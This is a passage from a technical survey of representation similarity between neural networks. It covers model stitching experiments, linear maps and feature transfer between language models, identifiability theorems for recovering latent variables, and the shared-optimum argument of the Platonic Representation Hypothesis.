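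Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with random noise clustered by class. When they stitched the noise into a ResNet-50 image classifier at the final layer, it reached 100% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 76% on real images. The formula above predicts this, since the receiver has only 1,000 classes and a width of 2,048. The noise also reached 97% when stitched in before the third block of layers, but only about 4% before the second. They conclude that the result of stitching depends on how well the sender separates the classes, not on what the representation encodes.

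Stitching can also match layers that have different functions. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that S was producing unfamiliar representations that happened to give good results. Balogh and Jelasity confirmed this by training detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations. The detectors could usually distinguish stitched activations from normal ones easily. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched layers within a single vision transformer, a layer was its own best replacement only 24% of the time.

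To fix this, they propose first fitting S by least squares, so that S f(x) is as close as possible to the receiver's own representation, and then measuring accuracy. With this method, every layer matched itself best. For the final layer, the method amounts to linear regression followed by a check that the receiver's output layer can use the result.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) gives a different explanation for the false matches, which is that ordinary stitching doesn't account for the input changes each network is invariant to. A version that accounts for these invariances was better at distinguishing networks that rely on different cues.

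The capacity of S also matters, because a large nonlinear network in its place could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained sender into a trained receiver and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes using a randomly initialised sender to estimate how much S learns by itself.

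### Designing a fair test

A fair test of whether training leads to linear equivalence has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions as closely as possible:

1. Train two networks of the same width on the same data and outputs, changing only the random seed. Measure how close their predictions are on held-out inputs, using the logit distance as well as the loss.
2. Compare the vectors that enter the output layer, after any final normalisation. If the unembedding differences do not span all d dimensions, as in a ten-class classifier, first project each representation onto the span of its own network's differences.
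3. Use many more inputs than dimensions. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA settled down at about 10,000 images, but CCA on wide layers may need more. For language models, put whole documents in either the fitting set or the test set, because neighbouring tokens have related representations.
4. Fit the linear map on one set of inputs and compute R² on another, in both directions. Then compute the canonical correlations on held-out inputs and report them one by one, since an average can hide disagreement in the weaker directions.
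5. Pass the mapped representation A f(x) through the second network's output layer and compare the resulting probabilities with the first network's. This tests whether the unembeddings change by A⁻ᵀ, as the theorem requires.
6. Repeat the measurements on untrained networks with the same architecture. Their representations depend on the same inputs and may be partly predictable from each other, so only the agreement beyond this level can be due to training.
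7. Shuffle the rows of Y so that they no longer correspond to the rows of X, and measure again to find the level of agreement expected by chance.

Neural collapse can make two classifiers' representations match just because the networks assign the same labels. Subtracting each class's average representation before fitting the linear map removes this effect.

The researcher should also choose which layers to compare in advance. Gröger and colleagues point out that reporting the best score among many pairs of layers raises the score even for unrelated networks, and raises it more for deeper networks.

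It also helps to test the measure on pairs of representations whose relation we know. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, calls this grounding by design. We can multiply one network's representation by an invertible matrix and check that the measure gives a perfect score, then replace a few directions with noise and check that the score falls.

A poor linear fit between two trained networks would contradict the theorem only if their log-odds also agreed closely. Plotting the error of the fit against the difference in log-odds for many pairs of networks is therefore more informative than testing one pair. If the error stays large as the difference approaches zero, the likely causes are nearly linearly dependent unembeddings or a measurement mistake.

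## Experiments on separately trained models

A linear map can often approximately convert one network's representations into those of a separately trained network, even at inner layers where the identifiability theorem does not imply this. Few experiments test the theorem itself, because most compare inner layers, networks of different widths or classifiers with too few classes.

### The original experiments

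Roeder and colleagues published four comparisons alongside their proof:

| Training data | Networks compared | Width of the representation | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in the plane | two, with different initial weights | 2 | 18 classes |
| Billion Word, a text corpus | two small word-prediction models | 2 | the vocabulary |
| Patches of CIFAR-10 images | five pairs | 64 | the patches in a batch of 256 |
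| Web text | the four sizes of GPT-2 | 768 to 1,600 | about 50,000 tokens |

The experiment with synthetic points comes closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Roeder and colleagues trained one network to classify the points, then used its predictions as the true labels for two new networks with the same architecture. The new networks could therefore express the true function, and 18 classes are more than enough for a representation of width 2. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks rose to its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For the two text models, they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and plotted the match.

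In the image experiment, each network was given a patch from the top half of an image and trained to pick the matching bottom patch from a batch. Both networks in a pair had the same width and the same data, and there were more candidates than dimensions. The wrong patches came from other images in the batch, so a single matrix should relate the two representations at the optimum. The correlation between the representations rose during training, and also with the number of training images and hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). We would expect these trends if the networks' predictions were converging, but Roeder and colleagues did not report how far apart the predictions were, so the cause is uncertain.

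OpenAI trained all four GPT-2 models on the same web text with the same vocabulary, but gave them different widths: 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and applied SVCCA to the last hidden layer and three earlier ones, keeping between 16 and 768 principal components. Averaged over all pairs of models, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. Roeder and colleagues considered this consistent with their theory.

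The theorem does not apply to any of these pairs because the models differ in width. The result shows that the largest components of the final representation are similar across model sizes. This is plausible if the models' predictions are close, since directions with a large effect on the logits must then nearly agree. The weaker correlation at earlier layers is not evidence for or against the theorem, which does not cover those layers.

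The two Pythia-160M runs that Nelson and colleagues aligned with a linear map fit the assumptions better, because they have the same width and training data.

### Stitching image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching experiments, which compare inner layers, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They kept the late layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and replaced its early layers with those of other networks of similar design. They joined the two parts with a linear stitching layer, which they trained so that the combined network would classify images from ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs. One of the other networks had also been trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a dataset of scenes), and one on both.

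AlexNet alone misclassified 43% of the test images. The stitched networks had these error rates:

| Last layer taken from the other network | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi joined the networks without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, so the networks did not use the same coordinates. A linear map was enough to make the first layers interchangeable, but the fifth layer of the Places network was a poor substitute for AlexNet's.

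Bansal and colleagues extended the method to newer architectures, including ResNets with 18 and 164 layers and a vision transformer. They trained two networks of each kind on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Stitching them together raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points at any layer, and the result was similar when the two networks learned from separate sets of images.

Bansal and colleagues also stitched together networks trained by different methods. SimCLR, SwAV and DINO learn representations from unlabelled images, and a linear classifier then learns to predict labels from those representations. Stitching these networks into an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ResNet-50 architecture raised the error by at most about 5 points. For a SimCLR network and an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the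 stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points.

In some cases, stitching improved the network that received the early layers. Early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. Early layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the other way round. This asymmetry suggests that the better network's representation contained useful information that the other's lacked, so the two were probably not linearly equivalent, even though they were compatible.

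These experiments do not meet the theorem's premises. Most of the stitches were at inner layers, and even the final layer of a ten-class ResNet-18 does not meet the diversity condition. Bansal and colleagues also trained the stitching layer to predict the labels, not to reproduce the receiver's representation.

### Does successful stitching show similarity?

The main weakness Smith and colleagues exploited is that the stitch is trained on labels. One could object that the colour network in their earlier example might still have passed on shape information that it did not use.

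To rule this out, they trained a sender on plain patches of colour, without digits, and stitched it into a network that had learned to recognise grey digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits. The sender could not have passed on any information about shape, because its images contained none.

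In another test, the sender classified photographs and the receiver identified ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The researchers matched ten ImageNet classes to the ten species and trained the stitch on the photographs. The combined network was 88% accurate with the stitch just before the output layer, compared with the receiver's 78% on birdsong. Accuracy fell to 46% with the stitch before the fourth block of layers and to 15% with it before the first block, where guessing would give 10%.

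Another experiment stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The correct alignment of a network with itself is the identity map, which would score almost zero on this task. Yet training found a stitch that worked well, especially in the later layers. A stitch can therefore work well by changing which class a representation stands for instead of matching what the receiver originally computed.

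When Smith and colleagues used clustered random noise as the sender and spread out the clusters, accuracy fell, which supports their view that stitching accuracy depends on how well the sender separates the classes. Their experiments show that successful stitching is not enough to establish similarity, but leave open whether the networks Bansal and colleagues stitched were similar. A failed stitch does not establish that two networks differ either, because training may not have found a good map.

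A reply, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirms the problem and proposes a stricter test. For each training image, the researchers adjust random noise until the sender's representation of it is almost identical to its representation of the image. They train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's responses to these synthetic images, then test it on real images. If the receiver is sensitive to differences that the sender ignores, it will respond differently to a synthetic image and its original, so a stitch trained on the synthetic images will not work on the real ones.

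They stitched four senders into the same CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18:

1. the classifier itself
2. a copy trained from different initial weights
3. a network trained with SimCLR
4. a network that relied on a coloured pixel that gave away the class.

With ordinary stitching, all four senders matched the receiver well in the deep layers, even when the researchers fitted the stitch directly to the receiver's representation, an approach close to the one Balogh and Jelasity proposed. With the stricter test, agreement for the fourth sender quickly fell to chance. Agreement also declined more steeply with each step down the list of senders, so two networks that differ only in their initial weights are less alike by this test than ordinary stitching suggests.

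The stricter test requires more than linear equivalence on real data, so two networks could match perfectly on every photograph and still fail it. The synthetic images may look nothing like photographs, and the theorem relates two representations only on inputs where the networks' predictions agree. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* also acknowledges that there is no independent standard of similarity for checking the results, and its experiments cover only image classifiers.

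### Linear maps between language models

Early results for language models were mixed. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) stitched a 24-layer GPT-2 to a 12-layer one without training the combined model, then tested it on judging whether film reviews were positive. Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did not clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, obtained much better results by fitting maps to a large amount of text. They used one pair of models from each of three families, Pythia, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2. For each pair, they chose a layer of the smaller model and found the layer of the larger model with the highest SVCCA score. They then fitted an affine map in each direction on 180,000 samples of web text. They trained the maps to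 reproduce the other model's representation rather than to predict the next token, so finding some other input that gave the right prediction was not enough. They also added a penalty that pushed the two maps toward being inverses of each other.

To test the maps, they ran a text through the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. The table gives the average loss on new text, in nats per token:

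| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Early layers of smaller, late layers of larger | Early layers of larger, late layers of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals. This seems generous, because in five of the six cases the stitched model did clearly worse than both models it came from. With the early layers of Pythia 70M and the late layers of Pythia 160M, the loss was 0.85 higher than for Pythia 160M alone, which means that the correct token typically received less than half the probability that Pythia 160M gave it. The sixth model, which combined GPT-2 small's early layers with GPT-2 medium's late layers, did about as well as the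 weaker of those two models.

They also mapped each representation to the other model and back. Going from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1%. But this is weak evidence that the models are similar, because a space with more dimensions can hold an exact copy of any smaller representation. Going from the larger model to the smaller and back, which forces the representation through fewer dimensions, raised the loss by 1.4% for GPT-2, 4.7% for Pythia and 13% for Gemma.

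None of these comparisons meets the theorem's premises. The layers are in the middle or about three-quarters of the way through the model, the widths differ within each pair, and the models differ in loss, so they do not make the same predictions. Choosing the best-matching layer also biases the score upward. Repeating the fit with untrained models would help show how much of the match comes from training.

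### Transferring probes, steering directions and features

If a linear map roughly relates two models, tools built for one should be reusable on the other. Chen and colleagues transfer these tools using the rules for exactly equivalent models. They map a steering direction from the first model to the second, and they map the second model's representation back to the first before applying a probe.

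On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the full representation of Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M as one trained directly on Pythia 160M. Probes that used only a few selected features transferred less well, especially for recognising programming languages and human languages, but retraining them on the same features restored most of the accuracy.

For steering, they tried to make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in 20 other languages. They took the difference between a model's average representations of the target language and of English, and used it to steer either that model or, through the map, the other one. Without steering, the models answered in the target language at most 1% of the time. The table shows the results for six languages:

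| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for German and failed for Czech, and it tended to work better for languages that are more common in web text. This is probably because the map was fitted mostly to English text, in which representations vary little along directions specific to Czech, so errors in those directions barely affected the fit. For French, the direction from the smaller model worked far better than the larger model's own, so a model's own steering direction is not always a good standard for judging transfer. Steering towards general instructions, such as using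 a particular format, transferred less well than steering towards a language.

Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. To use a smaller model's autoencoder on a larger model, they map the larger model's representation into the smaller model's space, apply the autoencoder and map the result back. These three steps combine into a single new autoencoder, but its features can span no more dimensions than the smaller model's space has.

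The transferred autoencoders lost a lot of information. For GPT-2, the original left 11% of the variance in the small model unexplained, and the transferred one left 39% in the medium model. For Gemma, the figures were 21% and 42%, and for Pythia 17% and 52%. The transferred autoencoders were still useful as a starting point. When Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder for Pythia 160M from the transferred weights, it explained about 90% of the variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even including the computation used to fit the maps.

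Some kinds of feature transferred better than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. They called a feature structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

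All of this evidence comes from pairs of models that belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. Chen and colleagues also cite two other 2025 studies, by Lee and others and by Oozeer and others, that transferred steering vectors between language models of different sizes.

### Why inner layers might agree

The theorem allows inner layers to differ by any invertible distortion that later layers can undo, so it doesn't explain why a linear map often relates them fairly well. The main candidate explanations are the architecture, the data and the training algorithm.

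The architecture of a real network limits how far its inner representations can vary, because the later layers can undo only some distortions. Nelson and colleagues prove a precise version of this for layers that nearly preserve distances, and their experiments with small autoencoders support it. Two networks with the same architecture might also have related representations before any training, because they process the same inputs in the same way. This may account for part of the agreement in early layers. But it cannot explain why the later layers of trained networks stitch so well, since Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for untrained senders at those layers.

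These studies can't show how much a shared architecture matters, because they hardly vary it. Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks of the same design, though some differed in width. Chen and colleagues compared models of different depths and widths, but both models in each pair were transformers from the same family.

Lenc and Vedaldi's results suggest that the training data matter more in deeper layers. Training the sender on Places instead of ImageNet made no difference to the error at the first layer but raised it by 15 percentage points at the fifth. Because they measured error on ImageNet classification, the increase could mean either that the Places network represented objects differently or that it had not learned to distinguish some of them.

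The particular examples seem to matter less than the kind of data, since networks trained on separate halves of a dataset still stitched well. The labels also matter little in early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, "object" and "animal", or with up to half of the labels replaced at random. When they replaced the first half of an ordinary classifier's layers with those of one of these networks, the classifier still worked as well. It worked worse only when the network had been trained on entirely random labels. The images may therefore shape the early layers more than the labels do, although some connection between images and labels appears necessary when training relies on labels.

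Networks with the same architecture can also learn different representations if their training data differ. Smith and colleagues trained colour and shape networks with the same architecture on data in which different image features predicted the label. If two networks agree because they learned from similar data, we should expect them to agree less when each dataset offers a different shortcut.

**Training algorithm.** A large network usually has a vast number of weight settings that fit the training data equally well, and some of them process images very differently. Bansal and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, tends to find settings with essentially the same inner representations. They conjecture that any two networks trained in the same way on samples from the same source can be stitched at every layer with little loss. They also cite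 a 2020 study by Liu and others, which found that SGD can reach solutions that fit the training data but perform badly on new data. Agreement therefore holds for typical training runs but not for every solution.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence relies on stitches trained on labels, which can succeed even when the networks use different information. It also does not separate the effect of SGD from the effects of the architecture and the usual initialization, which might make most solutions similar whatever algorithm finds them.

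There is better evidence that the training procedure as a whole matters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. In the stricter test, two adversarially trained networks agreed more closely than two ordinary networks or one of each kind, although all had the same architecture and the same original training images. But adversarial training changes both the images the network sees and the loss it minimises, so the result does not isolate the effect of SGD. That would require changing only the optimiser, which none of these studies did.

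## When the learned representation recovers the variables behind the data

Two models can have linearly related representations even if neither contains the variables that produced the data. Suppose each photograph shows one object at a horizontal position z, measured from the centre of the picture. Positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 2. The classes are equally common and otherwise look alike. The log-odds of class 2 against class 1 are then

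3z²/8 − 0.69.

If a classifier's representation is a single number, then at the population optimum that number must be a multiple of this quantity. The representations of all such classifiers agree up to a linear map, but none of them can distinguish an object two units to the left from one two units to the right.

If class 2 instead had mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the log-odds would be z − 0.5, and every optimal classifier would recover the position up to a scale and a shift. To guarantee recovery, we therefore need an assumption about how the hidden variables relate to the outputs. The usual assumption is that the true log-odds are linear in the hidden variables.

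### Clusters on a sphere

Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classifiers recover the hidden variables up to a linear map if the images arise in the following way:

1. The process picks a class c, with every class equally likely.
2. It draws a vector z of n hidden variables from a cluster around the class's own direction v_c. All these vectors have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a normal distribution.
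3. A fixed continuous function turns z into an image x. It can be highly nonlinear, but it must never turn two different vectors into the same image.

Training uses only the images and their class labels. Since all clusters are equally tight and all classes equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), where the sum runs over all classes c′.

This is an inner-product model with z as the representation and κv_c as the unembedding. We can therefore apply the agreement theorem with the data-generating process as one of the two models. At the population optimum, the network's probabilities equal the true ones, and subtracting a reference class c₀ gives

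f(x)·(g(c) − g(c₀)) = κ z·(v_c − v_c₀).

Suppose the differences between class directions span all n dimensions, which takes at least n + 1 classes, and the network's representation also has width n. Then f(x) = A z, where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input x.

For example, let κ = 2 and let three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For an image with hidden variables (0.6, 0.8), the log-odds against class 3 are 4z₁ = 2.4 for class 1 and 2z₁ + 2z₂ = 2.8 for class 2. We can solve these equations for z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = 0.8, although the labels contain neither value.

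In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) analyze networks of other widths. A wider network's representation is A z plus a part that has no effect on the predictions and can be any function of the image. If the network is narrower than the number of independent directions of z that affect the labels, its optimal representation is in general a nonlinear function of z. They simulated eight such directions and trained encoders of widths 2 to 10. Below width 8, nonlinear encoders matched the true probabilities better than linear ones, and from width 8 upwards both matched them almost perfectly. The representations of networks that are too narrow might therefore agree with each other while all distorting the hidden variables.

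Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data that met its assumptions, and linear maps recovered the hidden variables. They also trained networks on simple classification tasks from DisLib, a benchmark of images with known factors of variation, and could decode those factors linearly from the learned representations. For networks trained on ImageNet, they decoded proxies because the true variables behind the photographs are unknown. Zhou and Klindt repeated the simulation on a sphere with ten random seeds and also found near-perfect linear recovery.

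### How well real images fit the assumptions

The hidden variables need not lie on a sphere. Zhou and Klindt prove similar results for variables with exponential distributions, and for variables with any distribution if the label probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of z. The second result suits photographs that people label afterwards, because the label then depends on the image's content rather than the reverse. Unequal class frequencies only add a constant to each class's logit, which an output bias can absorb. If the clusters differ in tightness, each class has its own κ, which changes the length of its unembedding as well as the constant. The logits are still linear in z apart from the constant, so the representation still recovers z up to an affine map.

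*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) makes a comparable assumption for models that learn without labels by predicting one representation from another. It proves that the learned representation recovers the variables behind the data up to an affine map when the prediction errors follow a Gaussian or von Mises–Fisher distribution.

The assumption that clusters overlap is harder to defend. On the sphere, every image has some chance of belonging to every class, and each hidden variable adds evidence about the class. A clear photograph of a dog has practically no chance of being labelled "teapot", so no population optimum exists. A network may then also be able to ignore some of the variables. When background colour alone identified the digit in the experiments by Smith and colleagues, a network could classify the images without representing shape. The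 theorem excludes such shortcuts by assumption, although *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that it is a sign that networks learn the variables underlying the world rather than just memorising shortcuts.

The labels also limit how many variables a network must recover. Ten classes determine at most nine directions, and a variable unrelated to the class, such as the lighting in many datasets, need not appear in the representation.

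*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) points out that a probe can read information that the output layer does not use. This complicates the ImageNet evidence, because in a classifier with more dimensions than its 1,000 classes can determine, a probe on the full representation might be reading the free directions. A better test of the theorem would project the representation onto the span of the differences between output weights before probing it.

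The notion of a true variable is also ambiguous. We could describe the same images by the distance to an object or by the logarithm of that distance, and a representation that is linear in one is not linear in the other. Under the theorem, the representation recovers whichever description makes the log-odds linear, which may not be the one a person would choose.

### Discrete concepts behind text

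Hidden variables on a sphere are a poor model of text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume instead that a set of discrete concepts, such as topic, tense and sentiment, generates both the text x and the next token y. Write c for a full configuration, which gives the value of every concept. The concepts may depend on one another in any way, and several configurations may produce the same text. But once c is known, the text must provide no further information about the next token. The true probabilities are therefore

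p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), where the sum runs over all configurations c.

The logarithm of this sum is not linear in anything simple. Liu and colleagues get around this with Bayes' rule, which gives, for every configuration c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left-hand side does not depend on c, so it stays the same if we average the right-hand side over configurations with the weights p(c | y):

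log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + b(y) − h(x, y).

Here b(y) is the average of log p(y | c), and h(x, y) is the average of log p(c | x, y). The first term is a weighted sum of the log-posteriors log p(c | x), the log-probabilities of the configurations given the text. Its weights depend only on the token.

The rest follows the proof of the agreement theorem. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ and inverting the matrix L of unembedding differences gives

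f(x) = A q(x) + b − L⁻ᵀ h(x),

where q(x) lists the log-posteriors of all configurations, b is a constant vector and h(x) lists the differences h(x, yᵢ) − h(x, y₀). This identity is exact as long as all the logarithms are finite. The representation is close to a linear function of the log-posteriors only if the last term is small or nearly constant across texts.

### How exact the relation is

The last term does not vanish in general when the text and the next token together determine the concepts, although Liu and colleagues state that it does. Configurations that the text and token together rule out have a log-probability of minus infinity, and they still count in the average h(x, y) if they are possible given the token alone. The relation is exact if each token comes from only one configuration, since then log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c). This holds in the simplified language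 of Jiang and colleagues, which has a different token for every combination of concepts.

For texts and tokens that nearly determine the concepts, they add two conditions. The tokens used to build L must differ very little in the information they give about the concepts. Also, log p(c | x, yᵢ) and log p(c | x, y₀) must differ by at most a small number δ for every configuration. By Bayes' rule, that difference equals

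log (p(yᵢ | c) / p(y₀ | c)) − log (p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x)).

The first term does not depend on the text, so if the difference never exceeds δ, the log-odds of the two tokens can vary by at most 2δ from one text to another. But the bound on the error in those log-odds is at least δ. The conditions therefore shrink both the error and the variation that the approximation is meant to capture, and do not guarantee that it captures much of that variation.

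A small example suggests when the approximation is good. Suppose the only concept is language, "le" follows 10% of French texts and 0.1% of English ones, and "the" has the opposite frequencies:

| Probability that the text is French | Log-odds of French against English | Log-odds of "le" against "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 4.6 |

The log-odds of the tokens are nearly linear in the log-odds of the language when the language is uncertain. Once the language is clear, the token log-odds level off at log 100, or about 4.6, while the language log-odds keep growing. A representation that contains the token log-odds would still separate French from English texts, but it would not be linear in the log-posterior.

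### Testing the assumptions on text

Liu and colleagues defend their conditions by arguing that a token typically reflects only a few concepts and that each concept can lead to many tokens. They acknowledge that the condition on tokens is hard to verify and might be replaced by a more general one. They also note that their theorem covers only the last layer, although other researchers have often found linear concepts in the middle layers and sometimes seen them fade towards the output.

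The assumption that c contains everything relevant to the next token is also strong. If a text gives a telephone number and later repeats it, c must include every digit. Under the model, c can even be the entire text, which trivially satisfies the assumption. The proof does not require the concepts to be ones that people would recognise, so the theorem alone cannot show that language models learn human concepts.

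In simulations with random networks of binary concepts, Liu and colleagues trained models to predict hidden parts of the data. Observing more variables made the concepts easier to infer, and linear classifiers then read them from the representations more accurately. This held for both sparser and denser networks. But accurate classification does not show that the predicted relation holds. In the example with French and English, a linear classifier works well even where the log-posterior and the token log-odds diverge.

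They also examined Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 models using word pairs for 27 binary concepts, such as gender. For each concept, they computed the difference between the paired words' representations and trained a linear probe. They then computed the cosine similarity between every difference and every probe's weights. The resulting matrix was close to the identity, as they had predicted. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a probe trained to separate pairs of words tends to align with the differences between them, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

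### Reading a variable and picking it out

If f(x) = A z with A invertible, a linear probe can recover every hidden variable, because z = A⁻¹ f(x) and each row of A⁻¹ contains the weights for one variable. Suppose a network's two coordinates are position + lighting and position − lighting. Half their sum is the position, and half their difference is the lighting. A researcher with labelled examples can find these weights by regression.

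Without labels, the relation f(x) = A z does not determine which directions correspond to single variables. For Gaussian variables, this is the rotation problem of factor analysis. *DSReg* (2026) points out that if the coordinates of a representation mix position with illumination, a controller that changes one coordinate cannot move an object without also changing the lighting.

For language models, a probe is not even guaranteed to recover the concepts. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576 configurations, far more than the number of dimensions in any representation discussed here, so the matrix A in the theorem of Liu and colleagues cannot be inverted. Different sets of log-posteriors can therefore produce the same representation, and a probe for a concept exists only if A preserves the relevant information.

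Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, reduce the problem by relating the representation to each concept's log-posterior separately, which takes only 40 numbers for twenty binary concepts. This works only if the text almost completely determines all the concepts. They note that many different decompositions could still produce the same representation, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any text.

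Other assumptions can also single out individual variables. One combines non-negative coordinates with a penalty on their size, and Zhou and Klindt prove that this works for exponential variables. Another, used in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), is that the links between classes and concepts differ sufficiently. Real data may not satisfy these assumptions. In the 2025 paper's experiments, skin, eyes and face shape remained entangled for the class "Age".

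Sparsity has not fully separated concepts in language models either. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the final layer of three Pythia models and matched each of the 27 concepts to its closest feature. The average correlation between a concept's estimated probability and that feature was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder.

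## The shared-optimum argument for convergence across modalities

A network trained on photographs and a network trained on text have no inputs or outputs in common, so the identifiability theorem does not apply to them. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola nevertheless argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such networks are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind both kinds of data. They support this with experiments and with a mathematical argument about an idealised world, in which models trained on different modalities solve the same problem and therefore reach the same solution.

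### From shared events to shared inner products

The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. Each modality, such as images or text, records events through a fixed one-to-one function, so each event always has the same record within a modality, and no other event shares it. Two events occur together if they fall within a certain time window. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a random pair of nearby events consists of a and b, and P(a) the overall probability of a.

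An image encoder f learns to distinguish pairs of images from nearby moments from pairs drawn at random, and it encodes both images in a pair. By the result derived earlier for contrastive models, its optimum satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ).

In a general contrastive model, c could depend on a. Here the inner product and the PMI are both symmetric in a and b, so c must be constant.

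Now let a text encoder f′ learn in the same way from descriptions of the same events. Since every event has exactly one photograph and one description, two descriptions occur together exactly as often as the matching photographs. The PMI is therefore the same in both modalities, and

f(a)·f(b) − c = f′(a)·f′(b) − c′.

### From equal inner products to a rotation

Let o be a reference event, and define u(a) = f(a) − f(o) and u′(a) = f′(a) − f′(o). Expanding u(a)·u(b) gives four inner products, two added and two subtracted, so the constants cancel and u(a)·u(b) = u′(a)·u′(b) for all events a and b.

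For any weights w(a), the squared length of Σ w(a) u(a) is

Σ Σ w(a) w(b) u(a)·u(b), summed over all a and b,

which is the same in both models. If two weighted sums are equal in one model, their difference has length zero in both, so they are equal in the other model too. We can therefore define a map that sends each Σ w(a) u(a) to Σ w(a) u′(a). It is linear and preserves lengths. If the vectors u(a) leave some of the d dimensions unused, the vectors u′(a) leave the same number unused, and any length-preserving map between the unused dimensions completes an orthogonal matrix Q. Therefore

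f′(a) = Q f(a) + t, where t = f′(o) − Q f(o).

The two representations differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection. If c = c′, we can apply the same argument to f itself instead of u, and the shift disappears. If the models have different widths, we can first pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

### A world with two events

Suppose the events are seeing a dog and seeing a bird, and that the same kind of animal tends to appear again soon:

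| | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bird | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each event has probability 0.5. The PMI of an event with itself is log(0.4/0.25) = 0.47, and the PMI of the two different events is log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92.

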